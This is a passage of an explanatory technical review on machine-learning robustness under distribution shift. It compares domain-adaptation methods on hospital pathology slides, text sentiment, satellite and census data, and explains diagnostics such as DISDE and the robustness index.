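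Self-training uses the model's own predictions on target examples as if they were labels. In Noisy Student, a teacher network trains on the labelled source until it stops improving, then labels the target patches. A student network then learns from both sets, with the colours and other properties of the patches randomly altered. The student would gain nothing by copying the teacher exactly, but the alterations make it harder to copy mistakes that depend on colour and push it towards rules that hold for every version of a patch. The researchers also tested Pseudo-Label and FixMatch, which keep updating the labels during training. FixMatch also alters the images.

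Self-supervised pretraining learns features without labels. SwAV makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to assign both to the same cluster. The network then learns the task from labelled source patches. If the alterations include colour changes, the features must rely more on shapes and textures, which are more likely to look the same at every hospital.

Every method in the table except the one in the first row used random image alterations in training. The table gives accuracies in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

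| Method | Fifth hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no alterations | 70.8 (7.2) | 85.8 (1.9) |
| Plain training | 82.0 (7.4) | 90.6 (1.2) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 86.9 (2.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 90.4 (0.9) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 91.3 (1.1) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | 91.3 (1.3) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 93.2 (0.5) |
| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 92.3 (0.4) |

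Altering the images added 11 points without any data from the fifth hospital, and no adaptation method added as much on top of that. The alterations include random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining.

SwAV did best. Its accuracy at the fifth hospital was within a point of its accuracy at the training hospitals, and its results depended much less on the random start. We can't calculate what share of the gap it closed without a model trained on the fifth hospital's slides for comparison.

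Four of the six methods did worse than plain training. If each average covers ten random starts, as the benchmark rules require for this dataset, DANN's shortfall is between three and four standard errors, while CORAL's is small enough to be chance. DANN may have failed because the labelled and unlabelled patches have different class proportions. Koh and colleagues used pathologists' annotations to make half of the labelled patches tumour, but nobody can balance unlabelled patches that way. Normal patches outnumbered tumour patches on all but one of the 50 annotated slides, so the unlabelled patches are probably mostly normal. Aligning features across such different proportions would force errors, as in the digit experiments.

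FixMatch and Noisy Student both combine self-training with altered images, yet their results differ by 16 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest this is because FixMatch starts training the network on its own labels while it is still inaccurate, and the network may then never correct its early mistakes.

### Results on the other datasets

The next table shows five more datasets from the benchmark. Each row has its own performance measure, but higher is always better, and a dash means the researchers didn't test the method on that dataset.

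| Task | Plain training | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Land use from satellites, later years | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads, new fields | 50.5 | – | – | 49.3 | – |
| Molecules with new structures | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |

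Noisy Student beat both alignment methods on every dataset where the researchers tested all three, though only barely on the animal images. But Noisy Student and SwAV beat plain training only on the tumour slides and the land-use images. On two text datasets, online comments and product reviews, no method clearly beat plain training.

For land use, the researchers also trained a model with the true labels of the "unlabelled" target images, and it scored 58.7. Noisy Student therefore closed 13% of the gap to that score, and SwAV closed 6%.

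The methods seem to have worked as intended, because all except CORAL beat plain training on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches. They may need image alterations that leave the label unchanged. Changing a slide's colours imitates a slide from another laboratory, but nobody has an equally good way to alter a molecule. For the animals, the unlabelled photographs came from cameras in neither the source nor the target, so the methods had no data from the target.

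### Widening the training distribution

SwAV's success suggests an alternative to weighting and mapping, which start from a given training distribution and correct for how it differs from the target. Pretraining on broad data can instead widen the training distribution to include the target's inputs, even if all the labels still come from the source.

Suppose the source hospitals' slides are pink, and tumour patches are slightly more purple because their large nuclei absorb more dye. A network trained only on these slides may learn that purple means tumour. At a hospital where all slides look purple, it would then mistake healthy tissue for tumour. Pretraining the network on unlabelled slides of both colours can teach it to represent large nuclei in the same way whatever the overall colour. The labelled pink slides then only have to show that large nuclei indicate a tumour. This works only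 if large nuclei also indicate a tumour at the new hospital, so pretraining still needs a stable relation between features and labels.

In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models*, Stillwagon, VandeLoo and colleagues (2026) adapted a network pretrained on ordinary pictures by continuing its pretraining on 130,000 unlabelled microscope images. They then trained it to outline cells using about 9,000 labelled images. On a standard benchmark, it scored about 10% higher than leading models that started from a network trained to outline objects in ordinary images. The models also differ in other ways, so the extra pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

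### Do large pathology models still recognise the hospital?

Several groups have pretrained large networks called foundation models on slides from many patients. Other researchers use the networks' features for tasks such as detecting tumours or predicting gene activity. If broad pretraining solved the problem, these features would describe the tissue but contain little information about which hospital it came from.

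*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the models' features predict the hospital more accurately than they predict the tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the hospital with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models. This information does no harm if the final classifier doesn't use it. But if most cancer slides in the training data come from one hospital, that hospital's colours become a sign of cancer. When classifiers got the cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image resembled images of another type from the same hospital.

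*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later study in which Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardising the colours and correcting the features for each hospital didn't eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

These studies use a robustness index, which looks at each image's nearest neighbours in feature space. In its current form,

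$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

where $SO$ counts neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and $OS$ counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. If there are 30 of the first kind and 70 of the second, the index is 0.3, so the hospital affects similarity more than the biology does.

Filiot and colleagues calculated the index for ten models on slides from the five Camelyon hospitals, and the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. Phikon-v2 had one of the lowest, 0.019. When they clustered its features, the clusters partly matched the hospitals but were unrelated to whether a patch contained tumour. Features from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single cloud, which suggests that the scanner strongly affected the features.

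They then trained the models further to ignore such differences, without using slides from these hospitals. Phikon-v2's index rose to 0.702, and its clusters now matched tumour status instead of hospital. Across three datasets, the average index of the ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other tasks improved less; for example, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

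Filiot and colleagues did not publish their training method, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one in detail. It uses a public dataset that shows the same pieces of tissue under 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. The network gets a patch in one version and must find its counterpart among 900 patches in another version. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of patch $i$ in the first version and patch $j$ in the second, the basic loss for patch $i$ is

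$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/0.07}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/0.07}}.$$

Suppose there are two candidates, with similarities of 0.90 for the right one and 0.76 for the wrong one. The network gives the right one a probability of 88%, and training pushes this towards 100%. All the candidates come from the same scanner and staining procedure, so recognising the scanner or stain doesn't help the network pick the right one.

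This is a form of mapping, but it avoids the main danger of the earlier methods. DANN and optimal transport only compare whole distributions, so they can match tumours in one hospital with normal tissue in another. Here, the data show which patches belong together. (Patches with different stains come from neighbouring slices, so they don't contain exactly the same cells.)

The robustness index rose for all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for the most robust one. These gains may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. On the same three datasets, the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier changed by at most half a point on average. Gene-activity prediction and whole-slide classification improved for every model, but predicted probabilities became less reliable for several of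 them. Explicit adaptation can therefore still improve large pathology models, but a large rise in the index doesn't imply much better predictions.

### Text encoders with and without financial training

In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question for text. They used pretrained language models, left unchanged, to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on these numbers to tell positive from negative texts. The source data were about 72,000 reviews of products and businesses, and the targets were film reviews and sentences from financial news.

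On film reviews, no method raised any encoder's score by more than 0.003. The encoders scored between 0.86 and 0.93 without adaptation, presumably because film reviews resemble other reviews.

The financial results varied much more. The score is macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two classes with equal weight. The small encoder has 600 million parameters and general training, while FinBERT had further training on financial text.

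| Adaptation | Small general encoder | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.796 |
| MMD penalty | 0.442 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD penalty | 0.637 | 0.891 |

Alignment doubled the small encoder's score, but DANN on its own lowered FinBERT's. Tran and colleagues think DANN removed the financial knowledge that made FinBERT useful. A phrase such as "operating profit rose" shows both that a text is about finance and that the news is good, so removing information about the topic from the features may also remove information about the sentiment.

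The financial test had only 93 examples, and these results come from single runs. FinBERT's drop in score with DANN corresponds to about ten sentences. The small encoder's starting score is suspiciously low, since labelling every sentence negative would score 0.28. Alignment may have helped mainly by correcting a tendency to predict one class. Adaptation also used the test sentences without their labels, so the scores don't show how well the models would do on new sentences.

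Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the encoder's pretraining didn't cover the target and can do harm when it did. The result for their largest general encoder complicates this conclusion. It averaged only 0.42 without adaptation, less than a medium-sized one, but reached 0.944 when they adapted it first to film reviews and then to financial news. The order of training seems to matter as well as what the pretraining covered. They also warn that the pretraining data may have included the test sentences, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

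Results for photographs are also inconclusive. *Unified Modality Separation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 9% from an adaptation method built on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines self-supervised learning with adversarial alignment. This method did particularly well when the network had not already been pretrained, which fits the idea that pretraining and adaptation provide some of the same benefits.

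### Predicting the result before adapting

It would be useful to know in advance which encoder and source will work for a given target. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026) propose a score for this in *PAS*. An encoder turns all the images into features, and the features of each source class have a centre. For target image $i$, let $d_{1i}$ be the distance to the nearest centre and $d_{2i}$ the distance to the second nearest. The score is

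$$\text{PAS}=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_i\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}.$$

An image at distances 0.3 and 0.4 from two centres contributes 0.25, and one halfway between them contributes zero. A high score means that most target images clearly resemble one source class.

With one encoder and product pictures as the target, the score was 0.29 when the source was photographs of everyday objects, 0.18 when it was art and 0.17 when it was clip art. Average accuracy after adaptation was 82%, 71% and 70%, respectively. Across four image collections and several encoders, the rank correlation between the score and the final accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.37 for the MMD. The correlation for individual targets ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, which matters more to someone with a particular target in mind.

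The score doesn't depend on whether the nearest class is the right one. It worked less well on a collection in which many photographs show several objects, because an image could be very close to the class of an object other than the labelled one. It also wouldn't detect a complete swap of two classes.

The score predicts accuracy after adaptation, not the improvement over a source-only model. A high score may only mean that the encoder already separates the target's classes, in which case adaptation has the least to add. The score also depends only on the encoder and the data, so it is the same for every adaptation method. For FinBERT, it could not have distinguished DANN, which did harm, from the MMD penalty, which did not.

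## Employment and income across US states, where the relation itself changes

A tumour looks much the same to a pathologist in every hospital, so a good image contains most of what a classifier needs. Census records contain less of what it needs, because two people of the same age and sex may differ in health, skills or savings, which the data may not include. If these differ between states, people with the same recorded characteristics will have different outcomes in different states. This changes the relation between inputs and output, and neither weighting nor mapping the data reliably corrects for the change.

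Researchers study this problem with the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. *ShapShift* (2026) describes five standard tasks that use it, including predicting whether someone has a job, earns more than \$50,000 a year or has public health insurance. The data cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, or 255 combinations of place and year.

Suppose a model predicts from age alone whether someone has a job. The source state has 80% younger and 20% older adults, and the target state has the reverse. In both states, 80% of younger adults have a job, as do 80% of older adults with a degree and 30% of older adults without one. But only 20% of the source's older adults have a degree, compared with 80% of the target's, and nobody recorded education. If $u$ is the unrecorded variable, then

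$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_u p(y\mid x,u)\,p(u\mid x).$$

The first factor is the same in both states, but the second differs, so the share of older adults with a job is $0.2\times80\%+0.8\times30\%=40\%$ in the source and $0.8\times80\%+0.2\times30\%=70\%$ in the target. Ignorability holds given age and education, but not given age alone.

A model trained on the source predicts a job for younger adults and no job for older ones. Its error rate is 24% in the source and 60% in the target. With the exact importance weights, 0.25 for younger adults and 4 for older ones, the weighted source error is 36%, far below the true target error of 60%. Retraining with these weights doesn't change any predictions, because all older adults get the same weight and most of those in the source have no job. A model trained on the target would predict a job for everybody and have an error rate of 28%. If both states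 recorded education, a model trained on the source could have an error rate of 21.6% in either state.

### Two states that look the same without labels

A second target state could have the same ages, but with a degree held by only 20% of older adults, as in the source. Unlabelled records from the two targets look exactly alike, so any method that uses only those records must treat both states the same way. But the source-trained model has an error rate of 60% in one and 36% in the other.

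Mapping doesn't solve this. To match the source's ages, a map would have to turn three quarters of the target's older adults into younger ones, and the model would then predict that they are employed. This happens to cut the error from 60% to 36% in the state with many graduates, but raises it from 36% to 48% in the state with few graduates.

The general reason is that $p_T(x,y)=p_T(x)\,p_T(y\mid x)$, and unlabelled target data determine only $p_T(x)$. This is also why $\lambda$ in the error bound for aligned features is unknown. An extra assumption, such as label shift, can connect the two factors. Without one, some outcomes from the target are needed.

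### Splitting a fall in performance into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method for finding out why a model does worse on the target. It doesn't correct the model. It requires labelled source examples that the model didn't see in training, and labelled target examples, though only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one.

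We can compare the relation in source and target only for inputs that occur in both. DISDE therefore uses a shared distribution, which is dense only where both of the others are:

$$p_{\text{sh}}(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

In the two-state example, this gives $0.8\times0.2/(0.8+0.2)=0.16$ for younger adults and the same for older ones, so the shared distribution is half younger and half older.

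Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the model's average loss on source and target examples with input $x$, and let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be its overall losses. The increase in loss is then

$$\begin{aligned}R_T-R_S={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[r_S(x)]-R_S\big)&&\text{harder but familiar inputs}\\&+\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[r_T(x)-r_S(x)]&&\text{changed relation}\\&+\big(R_T-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[r_T(x)]\big)&&\text{inputs rare or unseen in training.}\end{aligned}$$

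Nobody has examples drawn from the shared distribution, but propensity scores can provide the missing averages:

1. Train a classifier on the inputs to estimate the propensity score $e(x)$, adjusted as if source and target had equally many examples.
2. Weight each held-out source example by $1-e(x)$. The weighted average of the losses estimates $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[r_S(x)]$.
3. Weight each labelled target example by $e(x)$. The weighted average of the losses estimates $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[r_T(x)]$.
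4. Subtract to get the three parts.

These weights never exceed 1, whereas the odds used for ordinary importance weighting have no upper limit.

In the example, the model's error rate on the shared distribution is 30% with the source's outcomes and 45% with the target's. Of the 36-point increase from 24% to 60%, 6 points therefore come from familiar inputs, 15 from the changed relation and 15 from rare inputs.

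This split understates the effect of the changed relation. Without the change, the target error would have been 36%, so the change adds 24 points, not 15. DISDE attributes the other 9 to rare inputs because it measures that part of the split using the target's outcomes, and the target has more of the older adults whose outcomes changed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division is somewhat arbitrary. They reached similar conclusions with other definitions of the shared distribution.

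### Three employment models and their remedies

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE by predicting employment from 2018 census data. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the diagnosis should be. In the first test, they trained a model on people in West Virginia without using education as an input, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In the other two tests, the target was the general population, but the training data contained only people aged 25 or under in one test and too many of them in the other. A survey near a college campus might produce such data.

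The table gives the three parts in percentage points (with standard errors of at most 1.3 points) and the target accuracy before and after a remedy.

| Training data | Familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Record education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
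| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Weight the training data | 69% → 80% |

If most of the loss comes from familiar but harder inputs, weighting is the natural remedy because the source already contains examples of them. If it comes from inputs the model never saw, weighting can't help, and someone has to collect labelled examples of them. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the remedy is to record the missing variable or label target data. Recording a variable is often cheaper than labelling enough data for a new model, but DISDE doesn't identify which variable is missing, so someone has to guess.

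The last row shows that the diagnosis isn't always clear. Weighting worked well even though most of the loss was attributed to rare or unseen inputs, which would have suggested collecting new data. It therefore helps to check directly whether the source contains any of the rare inputs. If it contains none, DISDE also can't be used to determine whether the relation is different for them.

### Why alignment failed on satellite images

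Cai and colleagues also used DISDE to explain why DANN did no better than plain training on the land-use images from the last section. The source images were from before 2013, and the target images were from 2016 onwards. The researchers applied the decomposition to each network's learned features instead of the images.

| Part of the fall in accuracy (points) | Plain training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
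| Harder but familiar features | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation between features and labels | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Features rare or unseen in training | 4.6 | 1.5 |

As intended, DANN reduced the loss from differently distributed features, from 7.4 to 1.7 points. But after the alignment, the relation between features and land use differed between source and target, which added almost as much loss as the alignment had removed.

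DISDE may overstate the change in the relation here, because the researchers estimated the propensity scores with a logistic regression, and DANN trains its features so that a domain classifier can't tell source from target. If the regression missed remaining differences between the feature distributions, DISDE would count their effect as a change in the relation. In the extreme case, a classifier that can't distinguish source from target gives every example the same weight, and DISDE attributes the whole fall in performance to the relation.

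### How often the relation changes

Cai and colleagues chose their shifts, so their results don't show which kind is most common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined five tabular datasets, three from the American Community Survey and two on traffic. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has 22 settings, each with one source and one or more targets. They focused on seven of these and used DISDE to analyse 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of the pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%.)

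The next table shows one pair from each of the seven settings. The last column measures how well a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two accuracies.

| Prediction | Source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Due to changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
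| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over \$50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved within a year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
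| Income over \$50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift artificially by changing the proportions of age groups. Of the natural shifts, only the one over time came mainly from changes in the inputs. In these two cases, models that did better on the source usually did better on the target too. When the relation changed, source accuracy predicted target accuracy much less well, so the model that does best on source data may not do well on the target.

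Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain why changed relations are so common in tabular data. An image usually contains nearly everything needed to label it, while a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. But their figures come from pairs where accuracy fell sharply, so changed relations may be less dominant in milder shifts.

Some of these changes may also be label shift, which DISDE counts as a changed relation unless one applies the method to the outputs instead of the inputs. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 prediction tasks, found that the loss of performance was strongly related to changes in outcome proportions. The two-state example isn't label shift, because the share of people with a job is 72% in both states.

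*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2025), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, expands the WhyShift paper to cover eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the relation were still the most common kind of shift. Distributionally robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the set of targets considered.

Another idea is to use only inputs that cause the outcome, since their relation to it should be more stable. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested methods based on this idea on many tabular datasets and found that they didn't help on new domains. The theory typically assumes that the data include all direct causes of the outcome. In the two-state example, age may well be a cause of employment, but its relation to employment still changes because education is missing.

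### Finding the missing variable and choosing what to label

Liu and colleagues looked for the people most affected by the change between California and Puerto Rico. They trained an income model for each place, weighting both datasets to resemble the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. The differences were large for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

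Such jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added English proficiency to the inputs. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points. But adding it made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so a variable that makes the relation more stable for one target may not help with another.

They also simulated collecting 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico. Adding examples from the affected group improved the models more than adding randomly chosen ones. Finding this group required labelled target data, so the approach is more useful for deciding what to collect next than for starting without any.

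Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a more formal search. They first test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has an unacceptable loss of performance, then look for the variables that explain it. When they applied this to predictions of health insurance in two states, they found a large loss for unemployed people. This makes sense because many Americans get insurance through their employer, and insurance rates differ between states.

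Even a few target labels can help. In the two-state example, labels for 30 older adults in the target state would estimate their employment rate with a standard error of about 8 points, enough to distinguish 70% from 40%. Detecting a change of 6 points would take several hundred labels.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 7,650 pairs of states. They wrote each census record as text, used a language model to turn it into a list of numbers and trained a small network on the source. They then continued training on 32 labelled people from the target. For predicting public health insurance coverage, this improved performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points on the 500 worst of that task's 2,550 pairs. The network has already learned much of the relation from the source, so it only has to learn how the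 target differs.

These gains required 64 target labels, because Zeng and colleagues trained on 32 and used another 32 to choose the settings. This split worked clearly better than using all 64 to choose settings on two of the three tasks, public insurance and changes of address.

### Allowing for a change without target labels

If nobody can label target data, one can at least make the margin of error wider. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, assume that part of the difference between two populations is random. Many local circumstances make small groups of people, defined by their inputs and outcomes together, slightly more or less common, without favouring any direction. If this is the only difference, then for any characteristic $f$, including the outcome, the variance of the difference between its source and target averages is about

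$$\left(\frac1{n_S}+\frac1{n_T}+\delta^2\right)\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The first two terms are ordinary sampling noise, and $\delta$ measures the strength of the random shift. Because the same $\delta$ applies to inputs and outcomes, we can estimate it from how much the recorded inputs differ. Suppose each state has 10,000 people, $\delta$ is 0.05 and 40% of people in the source earn over \$50,000. With sampling noise alone, the target's share would be within 1.4 points of the source's with 95% probability. The random shift widens this to 5 points, and we can't predict the direction of the difference.

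Under this assumption, weighting people to match every difference in the inputs is wasteful, because some of those differences are accidental and correcting them adds noise. Jin and Rothenhäusler instead use

$$\hat\mu_T=\frac1{n_S}\sum_i\big(y_i-m(x_i)\big)+\alpha\,\bar m_S+(1-\alpha)\,\bar m_T,$$

where $m$ is a model of the outcome, and $\bar m_S$ and $\bar m_T$ are its average predictions in the source and target. With $\alpha=1$ this is close to the plain source average, and smaller values rely more on the target's inputs. The best choice depends on $\delta$ and the sample sizes. A second version also weights for a few inputs that seem to differ systematically.

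The researchers estimated the share of people earning over \$50,000 in one state from data on another. Both versions had smaller errors than standard weighting methods, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. The weighting methods' 95% intervals contained the target state's figure far too rarely. The new intervals contained it much more often, but still not often enough for states such as California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the shifts that matter for income may be larger than those in the recorded inputs, which would make $\delta$ too small for the outcome. They propose checking how the conclusions change with a larger value, but there is no way to work out from the unlabelled data how much larger it should be.
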